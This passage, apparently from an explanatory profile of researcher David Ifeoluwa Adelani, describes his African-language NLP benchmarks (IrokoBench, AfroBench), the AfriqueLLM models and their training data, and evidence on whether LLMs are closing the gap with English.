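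Adelani spent 23 months in London, where he worked with Pontus Stenetorp in the university's NLP group and gave two lectures on a course they taught with Tim Rocktäschel. Adelani, Stenetorp and others also developed AfriCOMET, a model that estimates the quality of translations involving African languages. BLEU, the metric he had used in Saarbrücken, can penalise a good translation for using different words from the reference translation.

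In *SIB-200* (2023), Adelani and his co-authors labelled each of about 1,000 sentences with one of seven topics, such as health or politics. Professional translators had already put the sentences into some 200 languages, so the team could use the same labels to build a topic classification test for every language.

Between February and April 2023, Adelani gave invited talks at Carnegie Mellon, the AI company Cohere, McGill and DeepMind. His talk at McGill, on NLP for under-resourced African languages, came about 16 months before he joined the university.

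### Posts, students and prizes in Montreal

McGill appointed him to a tenure-track post in August 2024 under its Fighting Inequities initiative, and he joined Mila the same month. CIFAR made him a Canada CIFAR AI Chair that year as part of the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy, a national research programme that CIFAR leads.

His IVADO funding supports riskier work. Adelani and his doctoral student Marie Maltais are studying whether dictionaries, grammars and word lists are enough to build tools for endangered languages that may never have much digital text. They hope to apply the methods to Indigenous languages in Canada, but IVADO reported in May 2026 that they had no formal partnerships with Indigenous communities there yet.

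In November 2025 Schmidt Sciences named him an AI2050 Early Career Fellow, one of 28 researchers who will share more than $18 million. His project covers languages of sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia and the Americas, and uses speech and images as well as text. In Mila's announcement, *Professor David Ifeoluwa Adelani Selected for Schmidt Sciences' AI2050 Fellowship Program*, he says he aims to raise at least 50 languages from low-resource to mid-resource status. The announcement doesn't give a threshold for "mid-resource", so it will be hard to tell whether he has succeeded.

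Adelani lists four doctoral students in *About me*: Maltais, Damaris Stephanie Ndjebayi, David Guzmán Ramírez and Senyu Li. His master's students are Victor Akinode, Jessica Ojo and Hao Yu. Ojo is first author on AfroBench and Yu on AfriqueLLM, the group's two largest projects on LLMs.

The group also does the speech research that Adelani had planned in his thesis. He and Guzmán Ramírez worked on OpenBibleTTS, a collection of recordings for training speech synthesisers in 37 languages. Listeners rated Google's Gemini highest in most of the languages tested, but preferred small single-language models in several African ones. Speech from the small models was also easier to understand. Open systems trained from scratch did much worse on text from outside the Bible, a problem he had already seen in translation.

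Projects Adelani worked on won four prizes in 2025 at two of the main NLP conferences. At NAACL, IrokoBench won an Outstanding Paper Award and WorldCuisines, a set of questions about dishes from around the world, won Best Theme Paper. At ACL, the emotion dataset BRIGHTER won Best Resource Paper, and a competition based on it won Best Task. Adelani was the first of 27 authors on IrokoBench and a co-author on the others.

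For *IrokoBench*, the winning paper, Adelani, Ojo and colleagues (2024) hired professionals to translate English tests of inference, school mathematics and general knowledge into as many as 17 African languages. The best of the 16 LLMs they tested, GPT-4o, averaged 59.0 in the African languages, well below its results in English and French.

### AfroBench

While he was in London, Adelani wrote a paper with Ojo, Kelechi Ogueji and Stenetorp on how well LLMs perform on African languages. They later expanded it into a much larger study, *AfroBench* (Ojo, Ogundepo and colleagues, 2023). The full version, which appeared in 2025, combined 22 datasets covering 15 tasks and 64 African languages. Many of the datasets came from Adelani's earlier projects, including MasakhaNER, MAFAND-MT and IrokoBench.

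The researchers gave each model a written instruction with every test item and scored its reply. Because a model's score can depend on the wording, they tried three to five versions of each instruction and reported the best result. They tested ten open models, which anyone can download, and two available only through their makers, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. For comparison, they used smaller models, such as AfroXLMR, trained on labelled data for each task.

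GPT-4o averaged 59.6 and Gemini 58.5, while the best open model, Google's Gemma 2 27B, averaged 47.7. On tasks with training data, the smaller trained models averaged 70.4, compared with 58.9 for Gemini, the best LLM on those tasks. The difference was largest in named entity recognition, where the trained model scored 84.6 and GPT-4o 40.7. GPT-4o and Gemini were slightly better than the trained model at sorting texts by topic.

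The one new dataset is for restoring missing accents, Adelani's first NLP problem, in Yorùbá and four other languages. A trained model scored 79.4, against 54.9 for GPT-4o. Including five worked examples in the instruction raised GPT-4o's score to 62.7. Examples also helped with classifying hate speech. Gemini first labelled a Yorùbá tweet calling Igbo people brainless as merely abusive, but labelled it as hate when given five labelled tweets.

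To measure the gap to English, Ojo and colleagues made a cheaper version, AfroBench-Lite, with seven tasks in English and 14 African languages. Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report*, which Adelani co-wrote, give results for some later models. These are average scores over the seven tasks:

| Model | English | African languages | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
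| Llama 3.1 70B | 80.0 | 39.9 | 40.1 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 80.6 | 43.5 | 37.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 79.5 | 52.6 | 26.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 82.6 | 62.8 | 19.8 |
| GPT-4o | 85.1 | 66.0 | 19.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.0 | 67.0 | 14.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 79.7 | 66.5 | 13.2 |

Open models improved most clearly. Gemma 3 scored nine points higher in the African languages than the previous version of the same size, with almost no change in English. GPT-4.1 had a smaller gap between English and the African languages than GPT-4o, but mostly because its English average was four points lower. Its African average was only one point higher. The English average is also suspect, because GPT-4.1 scored 73.9 in English reading comprehension, while Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, scored 93.7. The scoring program may have failed to recognise some of GPT-4.1's correct answers.

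Averages also hide large differences between tasks and languages. GPT-4o scored only six points lower in African languages than in English at sorting texts by topic, but more than 31 points lower at mathematics. Swahili, with over 2.4 gigabytes of web text, had the best results of the 14 languages, and Wolof, with five megabytes, had the worst.

Adelani also helped create *Uhura* (2024), which translates school science questions and TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat popular misconceptions, into African languages including Amharic, Hausa and Zulu. AfroBench includes the science questions but not TruthfulQA.

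Keeping such a benchmark current is expensive. Ojo and colleagues spent about $2,500 on each of the two closed models, helped by credits from Google and OpenAI, whose models they were testing. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) classifies both AfroBench and IrokoBench as dependent on outside computing, with no lasting arrangement for either. In October 2025 the project's website, McGill NLP's *How Good are Large Language Models on African Languages?*, still listed GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro as the leading models. A year later, the newest closed models in Azime and colleagues' comparison were GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, both from early 2025.

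### AfriqueLLM

The gap was widest for open models, which researchers can retrain. In January 2026 Adelani's group released AfriqueLLM, a family of open models adapted to 20 African languages by continued pre-training, the method used to build AfroXLMR. Others had tried this method on LLMs and found that translation improved much more than mathematics or general knowledge. In *AfriqueLLM*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for the training text and starting model that would improve all three.

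They measured the text in tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model reads. Their final mix had about 25 billion:

- **Ordinary text, 22.8 billion.** This was mostly web text in the 20 African languages. It also included about a billion tokens each of English, French, Portuguese and Arabic, so that the models would not forget them.
- **Python code and mathematics, about 1 billion each.** The mathematics was educational material.
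- **Machine translations, 324 million.** GPT-4.1 translated English web pages on ten subjects, along with mathematics problems and their worked solutions, into 17 languages.

The amount of web text varied greatly between languages. The team capped the largest collections at about a billion tokens and repeated the smaller ones. Yorùbá had 258 million tokens, and the models trained on them four times.

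Yu and colleagues first tested different mixes on Gemma 3. These are the results for the version with 12 billion parameters:

| Training text | Translation | Mathematics | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 52.5 | 24.1 | 48.2 |
| Ordinary text only | 65.8 | 23.8 | 46.7 |
| With code, mathematics and machine translations | 66.2 | 30.9 | 48.5 |
| With all of these and translated sentence pairs | 65.8 | 29.6 | 48.3 |

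Training on ordinary text greatly improved the model's translation but slightly weakened its mathematics and knowledge. The researchers think it was losing some of its reasoning ability from training on so much web text. Adding the other material reversed the losses. The team left out the sentence pairs, taken from a large automatically built collection, because they did not help this model even after strict filtering.

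Code and mathematics probably accounted for most of the effect. When a smaller Gemma model already had both, adding the machine translations changed each of its four test scores by less than one point.

The team then used the same mix on other models. This table gives average scores on the seven AfroBench-Lite tasks in the 20 languages, where the tests covered them:

| Starting model | Before | After |
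|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.3 | 49.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 40.3 | 47.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 54.8 | 58.8 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 31.5 | 54.9 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 33.5 | 59.1 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 40.3 | 63.6 |

These numbers are not comparable with those in the earlier AfroBench-Lite table, because Yu and colleagues gave the models worked examples, covered different languages and used another measure of translation quality.

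Qwen 3, from the Chinese company Alibaba, had little official support for African languages and initially scored lower than Gemma. After training, its 14-billion-parameter version outperformed the original Gemma 3 27B, which scored 60.7. The Qwen models also lost less of their ability in English and French. The 8-billion-parameter version's average score in those two languages fell by 1.6 per cent, compared with 10.2 per cent for Llama.

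Yu and colleagues conclude that a model's general ability matters more than how many languages it already knows, but their later test complicates this. Qwen 3.5 4B, which supports more languages than Qwen 3 4B, scored 57.1 after the same training, about two points more than the older model. It was better at translation but slightly worse at mathematics. Training it on five times as much code and mathematics raised its mathematics score from 30.5 to 34.2, above the older model's 33.1.

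Languages outside the training text gained little, so the group trained a version on 50 African languages. Average scores rose from 32.0 to 48.6 for five of the new languages (Ewe, Lingala, Luganda, Twi and Wolof) and stayed at 58.3 for the original 20. This is encouraging for Adelani's AI2050 goal, though the tests covered only a few of the 30 added languages.

The models also improved at translating longer texts. On health articles from AFRIDOC-MT, the adapted Qwen 14B scored 59.2 translating from English into five African languages, while a Llama model trained specifically on such articles scored 47.8. But AfriqueLLM is a starting point for developers, not a finished chatbot, because the team did not train the models to follow instructions. This was partly because African languages have little good training data for that purpose.

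### Is the gap closing?

In a May 2026 interview with IVADO, Adelani complained that someone in San Francisco decides which languages matter. He also said that collecting data is not enough, and warned that if a community lacks the skills to use its own data, "the technology will be sold back to them." African start-ups have used his datasets to develop their own models, and anyone can download AfriqueLLM. But AfriqueLLM depends on starting models from Meta, Google and Alibaba, translations by an OpenAI model and computing credits from Microsoft.

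He has also argued that LLMs work well in only a few languages. Princeton University's notice for a talk he gave in October 2025, *Scaling Multilingual Evaluation of LLMs to Many Languages*, describes their capabilities as "limited to a few high-resource languages", a phrase that also appears in the 2024 IrokoBench paper. Newer reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, have since done better in African languages than earlier models.

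In March 2026, the University of British Columbia's NLP group listed average scores of 36.0 for GPT-4.1, 50.0 for GPT-5 and 55.7 for Gemini 3 Pro on Sahara, a separate African-language benchmark from the university. Two of the four scores in that average accounted for nearly all of GPT-5's lead over GPT-4.1.

Models have improved similarly at grammar. For *AfriSUD* (2026), Adelani and his colleagues asked models to identify which word each word in a sentence depends on, in nine African languages. With one worked example, GPT-4o got 46 per cent right, GPT-5.2 57 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro 70 per cent. These scores and Sahara's show that models are improving in African languages, but neither set includes English, so they don't show how much of the gap with English remains.

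Models can also be less capable than their high scores suggest. In MGSM-Pro, another 2026 project, Adelani's group changed the numbers in school mathematics problems, and scores in many low-resource languages fell sharply. The change affected GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash more than Gemini 3 Pro.

Adelani's claim is strongest for languages with very little text. Azime and colleagues found that when GPT-4o was prompted in Fon, Tigrinya, Oromo or Bambara, it often failed to reply in the right language and often switched to English. With *TukaBench* (2026), his group found that models' safeguards are also weaker in African languages than in English.

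Azime and colleagues mainly wanted to decide which languages researchers should include in future safety tests. They compared languages by the amount of web text, translation quality, number of speakers and whether a country where people speak the language has a national AI policy. They rated 15 languages "fully ready" (including Hausa, Swahili and Yorùbá), 10 "mostly ready" and 33 "emerging". They put all other African languages, the great majority, in a fourth group that needs basic support first. These languages were missing from Flores-200, the translated sentences behind SIB-200, and so lacked a standard test for comparing them with other languages.
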